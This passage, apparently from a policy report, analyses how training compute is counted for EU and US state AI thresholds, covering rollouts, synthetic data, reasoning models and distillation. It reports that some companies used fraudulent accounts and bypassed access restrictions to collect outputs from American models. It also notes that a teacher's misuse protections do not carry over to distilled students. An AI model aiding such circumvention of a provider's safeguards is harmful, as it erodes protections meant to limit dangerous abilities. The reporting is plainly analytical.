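The highest total is 1.6 times the lowest. All four exceed the European threshold, so the choice among them would not affect whether the model meets it. But if the model had twice as many parameters, every total would double, and only the first two would exceed the American threshold of 10^26.

Discarded rollouts can add far more than this. INTELLECT-2 reportedly used 4.5 times as much compute for rollouts as for learning. At that ratio, rollouts would add about 4×10^25 FLOP to the total, more than pretraining.

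The Commission's general rule probably gives a total of 6.0×10^25 operations, because it counts rejected synthetic samples and leaves out work that only informed the staff. A developer who reads the American statutes as covering only changes to the parameters would choose 4.5×10^25. The total from chip records would be 7.2×10^25 unless someone excluded the abandoned run.

Erben and colleagues propose accounting principles that settle some of these cases. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because the current model generates them, and they would be much less useful for training another model. The principles would exclude synthetic data that a developer can store and use for other models.

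| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Not named | Count | Not named; general rule appears to cover them |
| Private, reusable synthetic data | Not named | Leave out | Count, with rejected samples |
| Abandoned versions of the model | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out if they contributed only lessons |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Not named | Leave out |
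| Several models combined into a mixture of experts | Add all, if trained together afterwards | Largest one only | Add all |
| Small items | May omit up to 5% of the total | No detailed tracking below 20% | Overall error of up to 30% |

The Commission's rule differs most from that of Erben and colleagues on combined models. They give the example of a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. The total is 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule but 10^25 under theirs, because they doubt that combining models creates many new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models, and that regulators might then have to add up the compute of all of them.

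Allowances for small items also matter when training has many stages. In the original ledger, generating the rollouts took 6% of the total, just over the Forum's 5% allowance. Learning from them took 19%, so a developer might not have to track that stage in detail under the 20% rule, though the rule would not exempt both stages together. These allowances made sense when everything after pretraining was tiny. For example, Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of the training of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original pretraining.

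To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them takes a second forward pass, which raises the work by a third, from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. The Commission and the Forum both exclude this repeated work because it doesn't make the model better. A chip's own counters would include it, so a developer that uses them has to subtract it.

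### Can developers trace the compute behind synthetic data?

Before the Commission adopted the guidelines, companies objected to its plan to count the compute used for synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement. It argued that developers rarely use an entire synthetic dataset in the final training mixture, and that it is "technically infeasible to isolate compute used for portions of a dataset". It also noted that no standard method exists for measuring training compute.

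Erben and colleagues give this objection some support. The compute needed to produce a synthetic example depends on how many candidates the developer rejected, so two identical examples can have taken very different amounts. Developers also mix sources. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed systems whose compute nobody outside the companies knows. A rule that counts the compute a company uses to generate its own data could also treat that company differently from one that buys similar data.

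The Commission kept the requirement, but its rule avoids much of the problem by counting rejected samples too. Developers therefore don't have to trace which samples they kept or assign compute to each. They need to know only the number of tokens generated and the size of the generating model. Public synthetic data, such as UltraFeedback, are exempt.

The amount at stake depends mostly on how many samples the developer rejects. Suppose it wants a trillion tokens of synthetic text from a model with 300 billion active parameters:

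- If it keeps everything, generation takes 6×10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the original ledger.
- If it keeps one token in ten, generation takes 6×10^24 FLOP, about 12%.
- If it keeps one in a hundred, generation takes 6×10^25 FLOP, more than the whole ledger.

A rough estimate is enough when few samples are rejected, because even a large mistake would fit within the 30% margin. If most are rejected, generation occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the developer probably has some record of it. The claim that tracing is infeasible is therefore weakest where the compute matters most.

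The objection is stronger for data that a developer reuses or buys. If one private dataset took 6×10^24 FLOP to generate and five models train on it, the general rule suggests adding the full amount to each model, but the guidelines don't address this case. A company that buys private data may not know how large the seller's model was or how many samples the seller rejected. It would have to ask the seller or guess, and it can't use the hardware-based method because the work ran on somebody else's chips.

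### Errors that better records would remove

A developer with complete logs from every pool would make almost no errors from mixed hardware, because it would know how many tokens each stage processed and would not need to guess a rollout pool's utilisation or average the speeds of unlike chips. Without such logs, an estimate from chip-hours could easily be off by a factor of two because of numerical precision alone, and wrong utilisation figures could enlarge or partly cancel that error. The figures in Erben and colleagues' comparison of 23 models suggest that the combined error is usually smaller when the basic facts about a run are public. People outside the company might not be able to see the logs, however.

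Even with complete logs, a developer could report either 4.5×10^25 or 7.2×10^25 FLOP for the same model, because the rules don't mention rollouts, abandoned runs or shared datasets. Reported totals also tend to be too low, since a developer near a threshold has a reason to prefer the reading that leaves more out. Regulators could close most of the gap with little effort by stating whether rollouts count, including discarded ones, and how to divide the compute used to produce data that several models share. They could also define utilisation and require developers to state the precision of each stage, which would let others compare a reported total with the chips used.

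## Does the total still say how capable a model is?

Total training compute still tracks capability, but only loosely. Among models of the same generation built with similar methods, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. Across generations the link is weak. In 2026 Anthropic released models that advanced the frontier but used less than 10^26 FLOP, which puts them below the threshold in all three American state laws.

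### How closely scores follow compute

Epoch AI has tested the link in reverse by estimating compute from capability, since many developers keep their training totals secret. Its researchers used models with known totals to fit a curve between compute and score on each benchmark. To estimate another model's compute, they read a value off each curve and took the median. They checked the method by leaving out one known model at a time and estimating its compute from its scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

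| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Compute implied by its scores (FLOP) | Implied ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |

The scores rank these four models by compute almost correctly, with only DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen-2 swapped, so the link between compute and scores is fairly strong. However, the errors are large enough to matter a lot near a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used too little compute to reach the European line of 10^25 FLOP but scored like a model well above it. Llama 3.1 405B used almost five times as much compute as Qwen-2.5, but its scores implied only 1.7 times as much.

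Epoch AI got this accuracy by limiting which models it compared. It fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because methods improve over time. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much more computation while answering, so their capability may relate to training compute differently.

Large training runs still have an advantage over small ones because some improvements in training methods work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might save a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If many methods behave this way, a small developer who copies a leading company's techniques will gain less from them than the company does.

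### Better data and better methods

A fixed number of operations produces a better model every year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much of this improvement comes from data and how much from model design and training. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

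If the two gains multiply, they give a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A 10^25 FLOP run using the text and recipe of 2025 would then match a 4.4×10^26 FLOP run using those of 2019. But Patel and Han's largest runs used only a millionth of the compute set by the European threshold, and Davidson's argument suggests the gain from recipes could be larger at full scale.

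Progress in pretraining seems to have sped up since then. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these losses for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

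Larger runs may explain part of this, but people close to the work give more weight to efficiency. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR commenter who considers loss a much better guide than compute alone for this reason. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), METR also found that the rise in OpenAI's scores on a broad capability index had not sped up nearly as much as the fall in its loss. So the gain in ability from a given drop in loss is not stable either.

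### Reinforcement learning

Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Then they learned to use RL to train models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough estimate that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and keep the same performance, though the factor varies by benchmark. For example, with $2 million of later training in both cases, $20 million of pretraining could match what used to take $200 million.

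A saving this large could move a model below a legal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took about 6.4×10^25 FLOP. If training compute shrank in the same proportion as cost, which fell from $202 million to $22 million, an equally good model would need about 7×10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first time a new GPT had used less than the model before it. GPT-5 was still better at coding and search. OpenAI had strong competitors and little time, and it could not quickly gather the data and run the experiments needed to apply new methods to a larger model.

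RL also explains most of the differences in a comparison that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026. He was arguing against using pretraining loss alone to limit AI development. The figures below are from 机器之心's account of his charts. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number.

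| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, since the two companies evidently measure loss on different text. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

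This is strong evidence against relying on loss, which RL does not affect. It is less direct evidence against relying on a compute total, which includes the operations used for RL. But those operations probably didn't add enough to restore the ranking. Epoch AI thinks o3 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which it estimates at 2.1×10^25 FLOP. That puts o3 at no more than about 6.3×10^25 FLOP, which is roughly GPT-4.5's total.

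Capability rose quickly in a period when the compute behind the best models rose slowly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period at that rate, but they did not reliably produce the best models. The best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

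Part of this loosening may be temporary. Expanding RL took little extra compute at first because it started as about 1% of the total. One estimate had developers increasing it tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon make up a large part of the budget. Each further gain would then take enough operations to raise the total noticeably. For this reason, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger totals with GPT-6. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly argues that the slowdown in very large pretraining runs was a pause, caused by a chip shortage and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models.

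### Computation while answering

A reasoning model does much of its computation after training. Suppose a model with 300 billion active parameters writes a 100-token answer. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 6×10^13 FLOP. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 3×10^16 FLOP, or 500 times as much. The reasoning may make the answer far better, but it doesn't change the training total.

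Capability scores depend on settings as well as on the model. In a comparison Anthropic published, Claude models ran with the best settings available inside the company, while OpenAI's models ran with their public settings. According to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores also differ from Epoch AI's because Anthropic added many private benchmarks. The Claude model Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 in Anthropic's version and 164 in Epoch AI's.

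Model rankings depend on the kind of task, even within a single index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering, so no single compute figure could predict both results.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On the day Kaplan's article appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took much less. According to backslashN's opening post in a LessWrong thread about the news, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining.

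McCandlish attributed many recent gains more to better algorithms than to extra compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, but the developer would use it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

This is the best evidence so far about a leading company's totals, but it is incomplete. Anthropic did not give a total for any model, list the models above and below 10^26, or explain its counting rules, such as whether they include discarded rollouts, synthetic data or the training of a larger model that taught a smaller one. In the previous section's worked example, the choice of rules alone changed the total by a factor of 1.6. A Claude model at 7×10^25 FLOP under the narrowest rules could therefore exceed 10^26 under the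 broadest.

Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, gave a much higher figure. He criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP as about 100 times too low for leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Sacks and McCandlish could both be right. McCandlish said Anthropic has no access to its rivals' figures and believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had already used 4.6×10^26 FLOP by February 2025, so 10^27 is plausible for the largest runs of 2026. Transformer cites an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of that size needs at least 200,000 GPUs. It would take 200,000 H100s nearly five months at 40% of top speed.

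Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models shows how far off outside estimates can be. He first assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, and now assumes 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. With the 6ND formula, these come to:

- 6 × (6.5×10^11) × (7.8×10^13) ≈ 3.0×10^26 FLOP
- 6 × (4.5×10^11) × (2.7×10^13) ≈ 7.3×10^25 FLOP

Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26, and he estimates about 3×10^26 for Fable 5. He expects the company's next large model, whose pretraining it has postponed to January 2027, to need about 1.5×10^27. If he is right, the most capable Claude models also have the highest totals, and compute still tracks capability within one company. The disclosure would then mainly show that the models just behind them, some of which led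 the field when they came out, were below the American threshold.

Either reading is a problem for a threshold of 10^26. If rivals use 10^27 and Anthropic gets similar results with a tenth of that, total compute is a poor guide to which company has the better model. If Anthropic's totals are typical, the threshold falls in the middle of the range of compute used for frontier models.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

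When its list ended in mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might have been. It counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one. The number must be higher now, because according to an April 2026 news report, tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold within months.

Even the figure of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI considers its estimates precise for only nine models. It labels 14 others low-precision and ten speculative, and three of those ten generate video rather than text. Nine of the 33 have estimates below 2×10^25, so an error of a factor of 2.2 could put them on the other side of the threshold. For some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores. Those entries aren't evidence that compute predicts scores, because Epoch AI assumed that relationship when making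 the estimates.

Models near the line also differ in quality. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2 and the newer Inflection-2.5 at about 10^25 FLOP, though Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of benchmarks. Its developers said they had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10^25 because it doubted that a better model could have used less compute than Inflection-2. If Inflection's statement is right, the better model may belong below the line and the weaker one on it.

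Far fewer models exceed 10^26. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These forecasts cover only notable models, such as those that are widely used or lead on some benchmark, and assume that the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. If other companies' totals are as low as Anthropic's, the 2027 number will probably be nearer the bottom of the range.

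### Missed models and needlessly caught ones

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 critique of compute thresholds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number written into law has a weak basis. Small models often overtake larger ones that are only a year or two older, because their developers have better data or improve them after pretraining. Researchers have also done badly at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She concluded that existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, and she preferred ones that adjust as the field changes and take other measures into account.

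Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reply that a threshold is only a first filter, which has to catch the most capable models without catching too many others. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 allows a rough count of how many of the most capable models thresholds miss and how many less capable ones they catch.

| | European line, 10^25 FLOP | American state line, 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models missed | No confirmed frontier model from 2026 | Most Claude models released in 2026, so at least three |
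| Models caught needlessly | 13 to 45 by mid-2025 | At least one, Grok-3, by late 2026 |

Three is a minimum. 机器之心 lists five Claude models from between April and late 2026, one of them a preview, so "most" means at least three with or without the preview, and the full list of releases is longer. These models may include some that led the field. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that one consequence of the 10^26 threshold was that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, fell outside the rules.

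The estimate of 13 to 45 unnecessary models assumes Erben and colleagues' target of 10 to 20 models. The low end is the 33 models the filter catches minus 20. The high end assumes that all 22 uncertain models also exceed the line and that only 10 of the 55 deserve attention. The filter still catches GPT-4, the most capable model in the world in 2023, although many newer models trained with similar compute are much better. Grok-3, at 10^26 operations, used more compute than most of the 2026 Claude models, which are much more capable.

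Hooker's critique fits the American threshold well, since that threshold missed models at the frontier. The state laws define a frontier model by its compute alone, so a missed model is not covered unless legislators change the definition. McCandlish accepts the point. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

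The argument that a threshold only needs to filter which models get reviewed has held up better at 10^25. Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 models is seven times that line, and nobody has identified a leading model from 2026 below it. But the list of models above the line is long and growing, and each needs at least a brief look. A brief look takes little work, but the European law imposes its duties on every model above the line unless the Commission accepts the developer's objection, and 33 reviews are a lot of work for a regulator.

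The problem is worse for a cap on training. backslashN saw Anthropic's figures as a serious problem for Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would publish advances in algorithms. The plan's safety depends on governments monitoring every cluster large enough to use those advances. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the drafters assumed, unmonitored clusters could become a threat sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and that a pause in development could not last as long.

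Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He supposes that methods available since 2026 make training about three times as efficient, so a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, a third of his estimate for Fable 5 itself. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would barely rule out such a model, and the next improvement in efficiency would bring it within the limit.

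### Drift from algorithms and drift from scattered hardware

Algorithms and scattered hardware push the total in opposite directions. Better methods make a model more capable than its FLOP total suggests, while training across distant sites usually makes it slightly less capable, because part of the work goes to waste. A simple formula puts the two together:

E = C × g / p

C is the training compute, g is the efficiency gain since some reference year, and p is the penalty for training across several sites. E is the compute that a single cluster would have needed in the reference year to make an equally good model.

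For a run of 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference year, Patel and Han's rate of 1.9-fold a year gives a g of about 3.5. The small-scale experiments with DiLoCo gave a p of about 1.6 for eight sites, so E = 10^25 × 3.5 / 1.6, or about 2.2×10^25 FLOP. The model trained across eight sites is therefore as capable as one trained with more than twice as much compute in the reference year. On one cluster, the same run would match 3.5 times as much compute.

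The algorithmic gain also compounds each year, while the penalty for spreading out training applies once and shrinks as models grow and methods improve. At 1.9-fold a year, algorithmic progress offsets a 1.6-fold penalty in nine months, and would offset Epoch AI's naive estimate of a sixfold penalty for 10,000 participants in less than three years. Algorithms are therefore the main reason a fixed threshold goes out of date, and this would happen almost as fast if every developer trained in a single building.

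Mixing chips barely changes the relationship between actual compute and capability, because an operation on an older chip contributes about as much to the model as the same operation on a newer one. It mainly makes the total harder to report correctly.

To outsiders, an incomplete compute count can look just like a better algorithm. If a developer reports 4×10^25 FLOP for a model that performs as well as others trained with 8×10^25, the developer may have doubled its efficiency, or it may have left out half of the operations because they ran on rented chips somewhere else. The model's benchmark scores would be the same in either case.

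## What happens to the count when a model learns from a larger one?

The count usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A smaller "student" model trained on the answers of a larger "teacher" can come close to the teacher on some tests with a small fraction of the teacher's compute. None of the four laws clearly adds the teacher's compute to the student's total unless the student reuses the teacher's weights.

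### Why a student needs less compute

Distillation takes two main forms. In one, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token at each point in the training text. This usually requires direct access to the teacher. In the other, the student trains on the teacher's answers as it would on any other text. Anyone who can send the teacher questions can do this.

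Both forms give the student better training material than ordinary text. A web page shows only which word came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have been reasonable. The teacher's written answers can be cleaner than web text and closer to the skill the developer wants to teach.

Distillation also saves the student from finding good solutions by trial and error. Suppose a student with 30 billion active parameters solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Finding one success through RL takes about 6×10^17 FLOP. A teacher ten times larger that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts, or 1.2×10^16 FLOP, which is 50 times less.

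DeepSeek compared training with and without a larger teacher model in its January 2025 paper on R1. It fine-tuned several smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. It also trained one of the same base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
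| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Same base model, RL without a teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 33.8 |

If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once took about 8×10^20 FLOP. Pretraining its base model took roughly 3.5×10^24, over 4,000 times as much. So the student's reasoning improved a lot while its total training compute barely rose. But the student needed a good pretrained base, and DeepSeek did not test students pretrained from scratch.

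The students also fell short of the teacher. The larger one lagged further behind in science, which depends more on stored knowledge, than on the other test, and the smallest was far behind on both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its models' protections against misuse do not carry over when another company distils them. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about those subjects. It published no model sizes or scores for this finding, and it has a commercial interest in stopping other companies from distilling its models.

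### The count for one student

In this example, a student model has 30 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens come from the teacher model in the earlier ledger, and that teacher has 300 billion active parameters.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (3×10^10) × 10^13 | 1.8×10^24 |
| Generating the teacher's tokens | 2 × (3×10^11) × 10^12 | 6×10^23 |
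| Student's total | | 2.4×10^24 |
| Training the teacher | From the earlier ledger | 4.8×10^25 |
| Total with the teacher | | 5.0×10^25 |

The student's total is about a quarter of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Adding the teacher's training raises the total to five times that threshold, which is half the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

If the teacher's own training isn't counted, it would be hard for the student's total to exceed the European threshold. The teacher would have to generate about 14 trillion tokens to supply the one trillion the student uses. If the teacher instead gave probabilities for all 10 trillion training tokens, its forward passes would take 6×10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 7.8×10^24, still below the threshold.

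### What the European guidelines count

The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The student in the example therefore totals 2.4×10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold. It still exceeds the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, so its provider would normally have to meet the basic documentation and copyright requirements.

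The result changes if the student starts from the teacher's weights. Some developers make a small model by cutting parts out of a large one, which is called pruning, and then train what remains on the large model's outputs. Since the compute behind reused weights counts, a pruned student's total would include the teacher's 4.8×10^25 FLOP, while the total for a student of the same size with fresh weights would not.

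The lifecycle rule, which says that a provider's later work on a model does not create a new one, may also apply when a provider distils its own model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the teacher has systemic risk, the provider could therefore have the same duties for the student, regardless of the student's own compute total. But a student with its own large pretraining run looks more like a new model, and the guidelines do not settle this case.

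The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines more strictly, and says developers of distilled models should take the original model's FLOP into account as well as their own. That makes sense when the student is built from the teacher's weights, but it conflicts with the Commission's explicit exclusion of parent models.

### What the American laws count

New York came closest to classifying a model by the model it learned from. Under the original RAISE Act, as the National Law Review summarises it, a model made by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. JD Supra describes knowledge distillation in the Act as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so training on answers from another company's larger model would have counted as distillation.

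Under the clause, a student model inherited its teacher's legal status instead of its FLOP total, so nobody had to add the two models' compute together. The clause would still have missed the student in the example, because the teacher, at 4.8×10^25 FLOP, was below the 10^26 line and so was not a frontier model. The student's compute would also have cost only about $1.7 million, at the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations. The act covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, which would have excluded most small companies that distil.

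Legislators dropped the clause in the March 2026 revision, according to Cooley.

California's SB 53 never had such a clause (DLA Piper, 2025). Its wording on modifications to "a preceding foundation model" arguably covers a pruned student, since the developer has modified the teacher itself, but it does not cover a student with new weights that only learned from the teacher's text. The result should be the same in New York and Illinois, which share the definition.

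### When a company distils its own model

A company that distils its own model can add up the training compute for both models because it has the records. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

If lawmakers wanted to count a teacher's compute toward its student's total, they would have to decide how to count it when one teacher has several students. Adding the full 4.8×10^25 FLOP to each student's total would count the same operations repeatedly, but that does no harm when checking whether a single model crosses a threshold. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students would avoid the repetition but create a loophole, because each added student would lower the others' totals. With five students like the one in the example, each would have a total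 of 1.2×10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. With ten, each would have 7.2×10^24 FLOP and fall below it.

Whether a student model's count includes its teacher's compute matters less if the law already covers the teacher. A company might keep its largest model private and use it only to produce training data. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for others. A private teacher used to train a commercial student arguably meets that test. In the American states, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases the model. But a student below that threshold would not need its own transparency report.

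### When the teacher belongs to someone else

An outsider usually can't work out the teacher's training compute, or even the FLOP needed to generate the answers it collected, because most leading developers do not publish their models' training compute or number of active parameters. The chips that generated those answers belong to the teacher's owner, who would have recorded the work as ordinary customer use. The exception is a teacher whose developer has published its weights and training details.

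In 2026, American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs, and Google documented similar attempts against Gemini, according to Just Security.

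Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, described further campaigns and attributed them to seven laboratories based in China. Its figures for five of them cover different periods:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
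| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, they came to about 1.5 trillion tokens, close to the amount in the worked example. Generating them would have taken roughly 1.4×10^24 FLOP, based on Nesov's guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have 450 billion active parameters. That is a seventh of the European threshold, so even a perfect count of the compute used to generate the answers would rarely decide whether a student model crosses it. Training the teacher took more compute, but only Anthropic knows how much.

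On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the accusation official in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop reported that the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

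A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. By mid-October the US had not put any of them on its Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The list restricts exports to named organisations.

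The sharpest dispute concerned Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Others commented on K3's origins around the same time, some of them before Kratsios's post:

- Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to distil, train and release a model, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.
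- Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, had already denied rumours of distillation and credited K3's gains to a new architecture, as 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reported. The same article notes that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.
- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.
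- Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to a lack of evidence.

Xia's timeline answers the claim about Fable but not claims about earlier Claude models. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's activity mostly concerns Opus and describes Moonshot collecting Claude's responses to train its own models.

Several developers and agencies separately reported that Chinese companies collected American models' outputs, so the evidence for this is strong. There is much less evidence about how much the outputs improved the companies' models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. The companies' own compute clearly still matters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown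 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all access to computing abroad.

### Why inheritance would need a cut-off

A rule that always added the teacher's compute would soon cover almost every model. The public web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so any model trained on it has learned a little from many others. If a student's data included stray text from 12 models like the teacher above, the rule would add 5.8×10^26 FLOP to the student's count, which is over every threshold in force. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data avoids this problem.

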